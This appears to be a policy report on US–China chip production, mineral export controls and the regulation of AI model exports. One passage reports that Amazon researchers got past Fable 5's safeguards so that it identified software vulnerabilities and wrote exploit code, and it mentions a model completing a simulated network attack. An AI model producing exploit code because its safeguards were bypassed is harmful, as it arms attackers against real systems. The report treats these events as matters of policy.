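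Analysts also differ on how far SMIC's technology has advanced. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, described N+2 as SMIC's most stable advanced process, with the best yields. Epoch AI says SMIC now mass-produces chips on the newer N+3 process, which fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips.

SMIC's finances reflect strong demand in China but are a poor measure of its AI chip output. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter and raised prices. Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the better-than-expected result were the power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers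 that surround an AI processor in a server.

### CXMT's memory

CXMT is a large producer of ordinary memory. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Citrini expects it to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 25,000 fewer than Micron. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to make because the manufacturer has to stack and connect several chips without ruining any of them.

Estimates of how much capacity CXMT will use for high-bandwidth memory differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast of 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. According to Wccftech, the South Korean newspaper MK reported a plan for about 60,000, or 20 percent of CXMT's production. The lower figure seems more realistic for 2026. The higher one is a plan, and Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had already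 delayed its HBM3 to the second half of the year. Epoch AI puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory about two generations behind the leading products.

### Linking more chips

Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The Huawei system is rated at about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's. But it draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

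China can afford the electricity more easily than most countries. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, roughly the subsidised rate in western provinces, a CloudMatrix running all year would use about 2 million yuan ($280,000) of electricity, which is little compared with the price of its 384 AI chips. Networking is a larger cost. The system needs thousands of optical connections, each of which can fail.

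Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. A system that large cannot give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip. Epoch AI describes a hierarchy of 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the whole system. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but data crossing the system passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published the speeds between distant chips, so its claims about the whole system are hard to check.

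Software has to keep the heaviest data traffic between neighbouring chips. This is easier with "mixture-of-experts" models, which have many parts and use only a few for each word. Developers can spread the parts over many chips, and the messages between them are small. Other workloads may leave many processors idle until data arrives.

Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are also less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since released much of CANN as open source and designed the Ascend 950 to support a programming style closer to CUDA's. The shortage of Nvidia chips may help too, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend find its faults and give Huawei a reason to fix them.

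In the longer term, Huawei plans to rely on "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Many of the machines that bond the layers fall outside American export controls. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 percent less power. Large AI chips are harder to stack because both layers have to work and larger dies are more often defective. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will. Epoch AI calculates that only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies work, which would leave about 1 percent of stacks usable. It does not expect Huawei to use the method in an Ascend AI chip before 2030.

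### Does Beijing want self-reliance more than compute?

By restricting the H200, Beijing is turning down computing power that Chinese companies want. An eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so a Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated 2026 output in computing power. If the stockpile is closer to the 80,000 chips estimated from Nvidia's latest quarterly sales, the share falls to 9 percent.

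The refusals also do little for Huawei's sales today, since it already sells everything it can make. For now, a company that cannot import an H200 mostly has to make do with less computing power. Beijing benefits later, as developers adapt their software to Chinese chips and investors can count on a protected market when they finance new factories. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese suppliers will dominate sales at home. Import restrictions alone could give them such a share, even if the country remained short of computing power.

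Security is another plausible motive. If China's government expects more interruptions after the halts in H20 and H200 sales, it has good reason to limit how much its companies rely on these chips, even if it wants them to have more computing power.

But Beijing does not apply the principle everywhere. It has approved H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while pushing companies towards domestic processors for inference. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. Even the analysts Tao quotes in the Global Times make a limited case for Chinese chips. They say Ascend and Cambricon processors can handle many inference tasks, but one expects the gap with the best American models to "persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

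Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. Beijing has tolerated this. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, MOFCOM objected that the rule disrupted normal cooperation between Chinese and foreign companies, which suggests that Beijing values access to foreign computing power. Renting also suits Beijing's industrial policy, because chips rented in Malaysia do not displace Huawei's sales in China.

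The two goals will be harder to reconcile after 17 February 2027, when the American grace period for overseas data centres with large Chinese customers ends. If Chinese companies lose much of that capacity and Beijing still refuses to release the H200s in Hong Kong, there will be much stronger evidence that it puts self-reliance first.

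## How does China use minerals and components as leverage?

China can hold back materials and parts that foreign chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers cannot quickly buy elsewhere. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing list of them. In October 2025 it also claimed control over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, but has suspended that claim until 10 January 2027. Its April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths, which led some car factories to stop work, remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

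### Why refining matters more than mining

Integrated circuits account for 74 percent of American gallium consumption, according to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Chips made from gallium compounds handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon, so phone makers use them in radio circuits and arms manufacturers use them in radar. Germanium lets infrared light through, which makes it useful for lenses in thermal cameras and missile seekers.

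The rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Heavier ones such as dysprosium and terbium help neodymium magnets stay magnetic when they get hot. Geopolitechs explains that lithography machines need dysprosium in their magnets for this reason, and so do ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer. These heat-resistant magnets are just as important in electric cars and missiles. Toolmakers also line the chambers of etching machines with compounds of yttrium, another rare earth, because these resist corrosion by fluorine plasma.

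China's share of rare earth production rises at each stage from mining to magnet making. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets.

Refining is difficult because the rare earths behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each pass improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5. To turn an equal mixture into one that is 99.9 percent pure, a ratio of 999 to 1, the refinery needs:

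ln 999 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 17 passes

A real plant also has to recover most of both elements and separate many others, so it may need hundreds of stages. For years the owner of the Mountain Pass mine in California shipped its concentrated ore to China for separation.

### Gallium and germanium

China began by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. Exporters had to name an end user for every shipment, which made it hard for foreign companies to rebuild their stocks, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). Even inside China, the price of gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024.

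In December 2024 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to American military users. It also stopped, "in principle", approving sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The notice, reprinted in Guangxi News' *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), makes people in any country liable if they pass the Chinese goods on to American buyers in breach of these rules.

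The ban raised prices more than it reduced supplies. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) finds that international prices for high-purity gallium and germanium rose by more than 200 percent, but that American industry did not use less of them. It concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage over the United States.

Trade through other countries may be part of the explanation, since the United States also buys gallium from Canada, Germany and Japan. Germany no longer produces primary gallium, so its exporters must be selling recycled, refined or re-exported metal. But total consumption is an imperfect measure of the damage, because it could stay level even if a single weapons plant ran short of gallium.

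### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covers their alloys, oxides and other compounds, and magnets that contain them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It applies to buyers in every country.

These licences disrupted foreign industry far more than the gallium ban did, although they did not prohibit exports. China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets in May 2025, 74 percent less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car. In early June, CLEPA, the European car-parts association, said China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications companies had filed.

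Magnet exports recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes in August, but some materials remained scarce outside China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe, 45 times its price in January, while it still cost about $7 in China. The gap suggests that China had plenty of yttrium oxide but foreign buyers lacked export permission.

In December 2025 MOFCOM said it had granted some general licences, which allow repeated shipments to the same customer. These licences reduce delays, but MOFCOM can still decide which companies receive them.

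### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 China announced a much broader set of controls, shortly after Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Geopolitechs describes the main measures:

- licences for five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium
- controls on equipment and chemicals for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets
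- controls on high-performance lithium batteries, battery materials and synthetic diamond products
- controls on rare-earth technology, including help that Chinese citizens give to foreign refineries (Announcement No. 62)
- controls on certain goods made outside China (Announcement No. 61)

MOFCOM also put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The Canadian company takes chips apart to find out who made them, and had found TSMC components in a Huawei AI processor.

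Most of the package never took effect because MOFCOM suspended it on 7 November as part of the trade truce. The controls on batteries, diamonds, equipment and the five additional rare earths were due to start the next day. Announcement No. 62 and one part of No. 61 had already applied for about four weeks.

### How Announcement No. 61 works

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require companies outside mainland China to get a Chinese licence before they ship certain rare-earth goods to another foreign country. The goods are mainly magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium, parts that contain these magnets, and "targets", the blocks of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. A licence would be necessary in three cases:

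- **Chinese content:** a foreign company made the item, and controlled Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 percent of its value.
- **Chinese technology:** a foreign company made the item with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet production or recycling.
- **Chinese origin:** the item itself came from China, whatever its value.

CSET's English translation suggests that the technology case also requires Chinese rare earths. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reads it as requiring only the use of Chinese technology, which fits the Chinese text better.

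MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control and watch lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies own at least 50 percent. It would review applications case by case if the items were for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials used to make those chips. It would do the same for items used in research on AI with potential military uses.

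Case-by-case review would give MOFCOM a say over factories that have no direct dealings with China. MOFCOM would also learn about those factories, because applicants have to disclose their contracts and end users. Suppliers would have to declare how much controlled Chinese material each item contained and pass that declaration down the supply chain.

### A magnet in a lithography machine

Suppose a German company makes a $2,000 magnet for a lithography machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands. The magnet weighs 10 kilograms and is 3 percent dysprosium, all of it from China. At $300 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth:

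10 kg × 3% × $300 = $90

That is 4.5 percent of the magnet's value, well above 0.1 percent. If Announcement No. 61 were in force, the German company would need a Chinese licence to send the magnet to the Netherlands. MOFCOM would review the application case by case if ASML's customer planned to make advanced chips with the machine.

The German company might instead build the magnet, which contains $90 of dysprosium, into a motor and sell that. If the motor cost $50,000, the dysprosium would make up 0.18 percent of its value and the company would still need a licence. In a $500,000 assembly, the share would fall to 0.018 percent and the company would not need one. The cut-off is an item worth $90,000.

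A finished lithography machine would be far below the threshold. A machine worth $200 million would have to contain $200,000 of controlled Chinese rare earths, or about 670 kilograms of dysprosium, to reach it. The content rule would therefore affect ASML mainly when it buys magnets or ships spare parts. Geopolitechs cites a report that the company was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

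The threshold also depends on the price of dysprosium. If a shortage raised the price to $850 a kilogram, the magnet would contain $255 of dysprosium, and the rule would cover parts worth up to $255,000. By restricting supply, China could bring more foreign goods under its jurisdiction.

### Comparison with the American rules

Geopolitechs finds that the three cases closely match American rules on foreign goods with American content, foreign goods made with American technology, and goods of American origin, although the thresholds and destinations differ.

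| | Announcement No. 61 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled content in foreign goods | At least 0.1 percent of value | More than 25 percent for most goods going to China, but any amount for some chipmaking machines |
| Foreign goods made with controlled technology | Listed rare-earth goods | Listed products made with certain American technology, software or equipment |
| Where a licence is needed | Shipments to any country outside China | Depends on the product, destination, user and use |
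| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered at 50 percent ownership | Covered at 50 percent ownership, but suspended |

The 0.1 percent threshold isn't directly comparable to the usual American one, which is 250 times as high, because MOFCOM would count only the value of the rare earths, while BIS counts the full value of controlled American parts. If MOFCOM counted the magnet's full $2,000 value, the $500,000 assembly would have 0.4 percent Chinese content and would need a licence.

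Announcement No. 61 covers more destinations. A German company would need Beijing's permission to supply a Dutch customer, even if neither exported anything to the United States. But MOFCOM has never enforced the rules on foreign-made goods, so there is no evidence of how well it could trace tiny amounts of dysprosium through foreign supply chains.

China had already tried a less formal approach. After the April 2025 controls, it sent letters to South Korean manufacturers telling them not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths, according to South Korean reports cited by Geopolitechs.

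### What is in force now

The suspension of the October package was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a trade-measures database entry, gives 11 January as the new start date for Announcement No. 61.

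MOFCOM separately extended the suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January, in a notice published in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users still applies, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. The older licence requirement also remains, so civilian buyers in the United States still need Chinese approval for gallium.

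| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| October 2025 package, including Announcement No. 61 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

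China's October rare-earth controls could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk if fully implemented, according to an International Energy Agency estimate reported by the energy-industry publisher Enlit. Carmaking accounts for as much as $3 trillion of that, according to *Study* (2026), a summary by the US National Association of Manufacturers. These figures measure the value of goods that depend on the materials. Actual losses would be much smaller if China's commerce ministry kept approving civilian licences.

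### Nexperia

In autumn 2025, China stopped car production abroad by withholding some of the simplest chips in a car. The Dutch company Nexperia makes these chips, which include diodes and transistors. It manufactures about 70 percent of its chips in Europe and has them packaged in China, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. Volkswagen uses about 2,000 Nexperia chips in each vehicle.

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia under a 1952 law because it feared Wingtech would move key technology to China. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. In late October, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to the plant, saying the plant had not paid for them.

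The effects reached car factories within weeks. Honda halved output at its plant in Ontario on 27 October, according to Caixin Global (2025), and halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll* (2025). Nissan also cut production, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours.

Honda expected chip shortages to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles that financial year, according to the trade publication SemiMedia. That is about 1.4 million yen, or $9,000, for each lost sale, although many of the missing chips cost only a few cents. Nexperia supplied only about 5 percent of the market for this kind of car chip, but carmakers have to test replacements before they can use them.

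China began to exempt some exports in early November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, so China secured one of its demands in about seven weeks. Wingtech did not regain control, however, because the court's measures remained in place.

Nexperia has since come close to splitting in two. Its Chinese unit began requiring payment in yuan and found a supply of wafers in China. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion in damages (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

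Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech has sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, but in November the Dutch court ordered it to withdraw the claim and threatened penalties of up to €300 million.

### How long can the leverage last?

China's hold over gallium is probably the easiest to break. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). They can recover the metal at existing alumina refineries and do not need to produce much of it. But buyers have to be willing to pay more, because China has enough spare capacity to undercut new producers.

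Stockpiling gallium would also be cheap. Three years of American imports at the 2025 level would cost around $90 million, even at twice the 2025 price. But China's licensing system makes it hard to buy the metal without a committed end user. The IEA regards stockpiles as a short-term buffer, which would give factories time to find other suppliers but would not replace a refinery.

Replacing China's supply of heavy rare earths will take longer. Refining outside China is growing but remains small, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review of IEA data by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. It also reports that global investment in critical minerals fell 9 percent in 2025, the year China's controls did the most damage. The Australian company Lynas began producing separated dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. In July 2025, the US Defense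 Department guaranteed Mountain Pass's owner, MP Materials, a minimum price for its neodymium and praseodymium, which protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices.

Money alone will not provide the necessary skills. The Chinese company Shenghe Resources helped MP Materials develop Mountain Pass, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. If Announcement No. 62 takes effect, Chinese companies and engineers will need a licence to give that kind of help.

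Manufacturers can reduce their need for rare earths in the meantime. Magnet makers can use less dysprosium by concentrating it near the surface of the crystals in a magnet, where it is most effective. BMW and Renault sell electric cars whose motors have no permanent magnets. These options suit a carmaker designing a new model better than a toolmaker or arms manufacturer, which may need a small, powerful magnet that works at high temperatures. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate heat well, but China controls their export too.

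The suspensions may prolong China's leverage. A long cut-off would raise prices and persuade investors to fund refineries elsewhere, while two-month extensions keep most materials flowing and leave investors unsure whether a new plant would find customers. For several more years, China could probably cause serious shortages of heavy rare earths, especially if other governments do not guarantee prices or purchases.

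## Which AI models may leave each country?

The United States has no standing control on exports of AI models. In November 2026 it removed the only one it had, which it had never enforced. It had restricted two models from one company by letter that June. In October 2026 China published a draft list that would require licences to export its most capable closed models. Chinese exporters must already register many transfers of the technologies on that list.

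Models are much harder to stop at a border than gallium or magnets. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills about 2 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A 10-gigabit connection can send the model abroad in under half an hour, and two servers with eight H200 chips each have enough memory to run it. In practice, a government has to regulate the developer.

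*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on any access to it. A government has to decide which to use because a developer can serve foreign customers without sending them the weights. China's draft concentrates on transfers of the technology itself, while the American letter of June 2026 also covered access.

### The American control on closed weights

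The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the Commerce Control List as 4E091. The control covered only "certain closed" weights, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), and only if training the model took at least 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open models improved, whichever country the open models came from.

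A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. A model that used 100 billion parameters per token would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

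Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* reports that BIS also wrote a version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for these weights, so the control could have applied to some models trained abroad. It adds that BIS warned American cloud companies to watch for foreign-owned customers who trained an advanced model in the United States and then took the weights away.

American developers of closed models rarely give customers the weights, so the control would have changed little for most users. It would have mattered more for hosting, because copying a covered model to a Brazilian cloud company's servers, for example, would have been an export. The licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft.

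BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it was slow to remove the rule. In February 2026 the agency sent the White House a new rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the old one, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the weights control was still legally in effect, even though BIS was treating it as no longer in force. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

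The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091, Morrison Foerster reports. No entry on the control list now singles out powerful models, but other restrictions can still apply to a closed model's weights. For example, an American company could not simply send them to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws.

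Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

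Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people could sign up with an email address and hide their location with a commercial VPN. Even a perfect nationality check would not have stopped an American from forwarding the models' answers to someone abroad.

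The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later tested eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit code.

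Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, so its results deserve some caution. But the government gave less detail to support its case. Lutnick did not explain the specific concern in his letter. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, and that another part of Commerce handled such assessments (S&P Global, 2026).

Critics also asked why the government had singled out one company. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market although it had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security. That conclusion may be too strong, because an earlier Mythos model had completed the same attack more often, and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos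 5. A bypass that worked more broadly than Amazon's could have given the public abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked, though Anthropic said no tester had found such a bypass.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

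### Whether access is an export

The order's legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which deals with military-intelligence uses by a fixed group of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes that choice as odd, because the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

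Commerce also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice procedure that the act requires, and whether other available models had the same capability. Kessler later confirmed that Commerce had not consulted other departments as it does for licence applications, and said it did not have to for an "is informed" letter.

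A larger problem is that using a model may not be an export. The deemed-export rule covers only the release of technology or source code, and a customer of Fable 5 exchanges text with the model without seeing its weights. BIS said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology is not a release.

Commerce could reply that distillation makes access almost as good as the technology. But the Harvard essay points to a close parallel in object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers a controlled release if the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code one.

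Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". He writes that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. That theory covers an answer containing an exploit but not a translation or a recipe. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two kinds of answer.

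The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. But applying it to them could also do the most damage, since it might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Other American policy makes the broad reading harder to defend. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote use, which would be largely unnecessary if the agency already had it. BIS still does not treat renting computing power as an export, so sending a question to a model running on rented chips is even less likely to count as one.

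Harvard Law Review considers whether Commerce could have used the control list instead, and says BIS had already rescinded 4E091, the entry for model weights. But GAO's decision shows that the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026. Using it would have meant reviving a rule the administration had called "ill-conceived", and Anthropic was not giving its customers the weights.

On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. It argued, among other things, that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, before any court had decided whether access to a model is an export.

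### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary checks on new models. The order directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls within the framework. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early.

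The order says it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

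The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may use it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler strengthened both groups' case by answering that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

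Just Security argues, by contrast, that a mandatory system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one without it. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, but it would risk a letter like Anthropic's, and a company can lose customers to rivals after even a few weeks off the market. These risks mean the government can win cooperation without a strong legal case.

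The arrangement also lacks much of what makes an ordinary licensing system tolerable, such as published criteria and a right to a decision. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

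### China's Announcement No. 48

China has put more of its plans in writing. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the technology catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26.

The bans would cover AI systems that write and mutate malicious code, while systems that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. MOFCOM's spokesperson said criminals or hostile groups could use malicious code against critical infrastructure. The American concern about Mythos is similar. The spokesperson also said that other major economies had imposed similar controls and that China was not targeting any country.

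The licence requirements were only a proposal in October, but registration began at once. Under MOFCOM's announcement, an exporter must register before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad
- allows someone abroad to use it, for example by licensing a patent
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign company or person, if it owns the technology
- makes any other transfer that MOFCOM has told it to register

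The exporter must name the recipient and country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. It must also decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement includes deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval, but it gives MOFCOM advance notice of a sale and officials time to intervene under other laws. A takeover such as Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, is a clear example of such a sale.

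On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the licence requirements as proposed, and the public could comment until 15 November. It is unclear whether MOFCOM has adopted a final version since then. Registration remains compulsory until MOFCOM does so, and the new catalogue's rules would then replace registration.

### Thresholds for models, agents, chips and clusters

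A large model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine that goes through the draft's annex:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first two tests can give different results for mixture-of-experts models, because their total size is a poor guide to the computing power used in training. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the compute threshold, but it would still need a licence because of its size.

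Unlike the fixed numbers, the ranking test adapts to progress. It also makes compliance harder for exporters, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases a new one, and different rankings disagree.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data". China's data-security law gives the strictest protection to core data, which bears on national security and the most important parts of the economy, and somewhat less protection to important data. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the export ban would apply to the models' core technologies.

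The draft also covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. China would ban exports of high-performance agents meant mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other agent technology would need a licence if it reached one of these levels:

| Ability | Scale | Required performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into 20 or more steps | 80 percent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 percent success on the steps |
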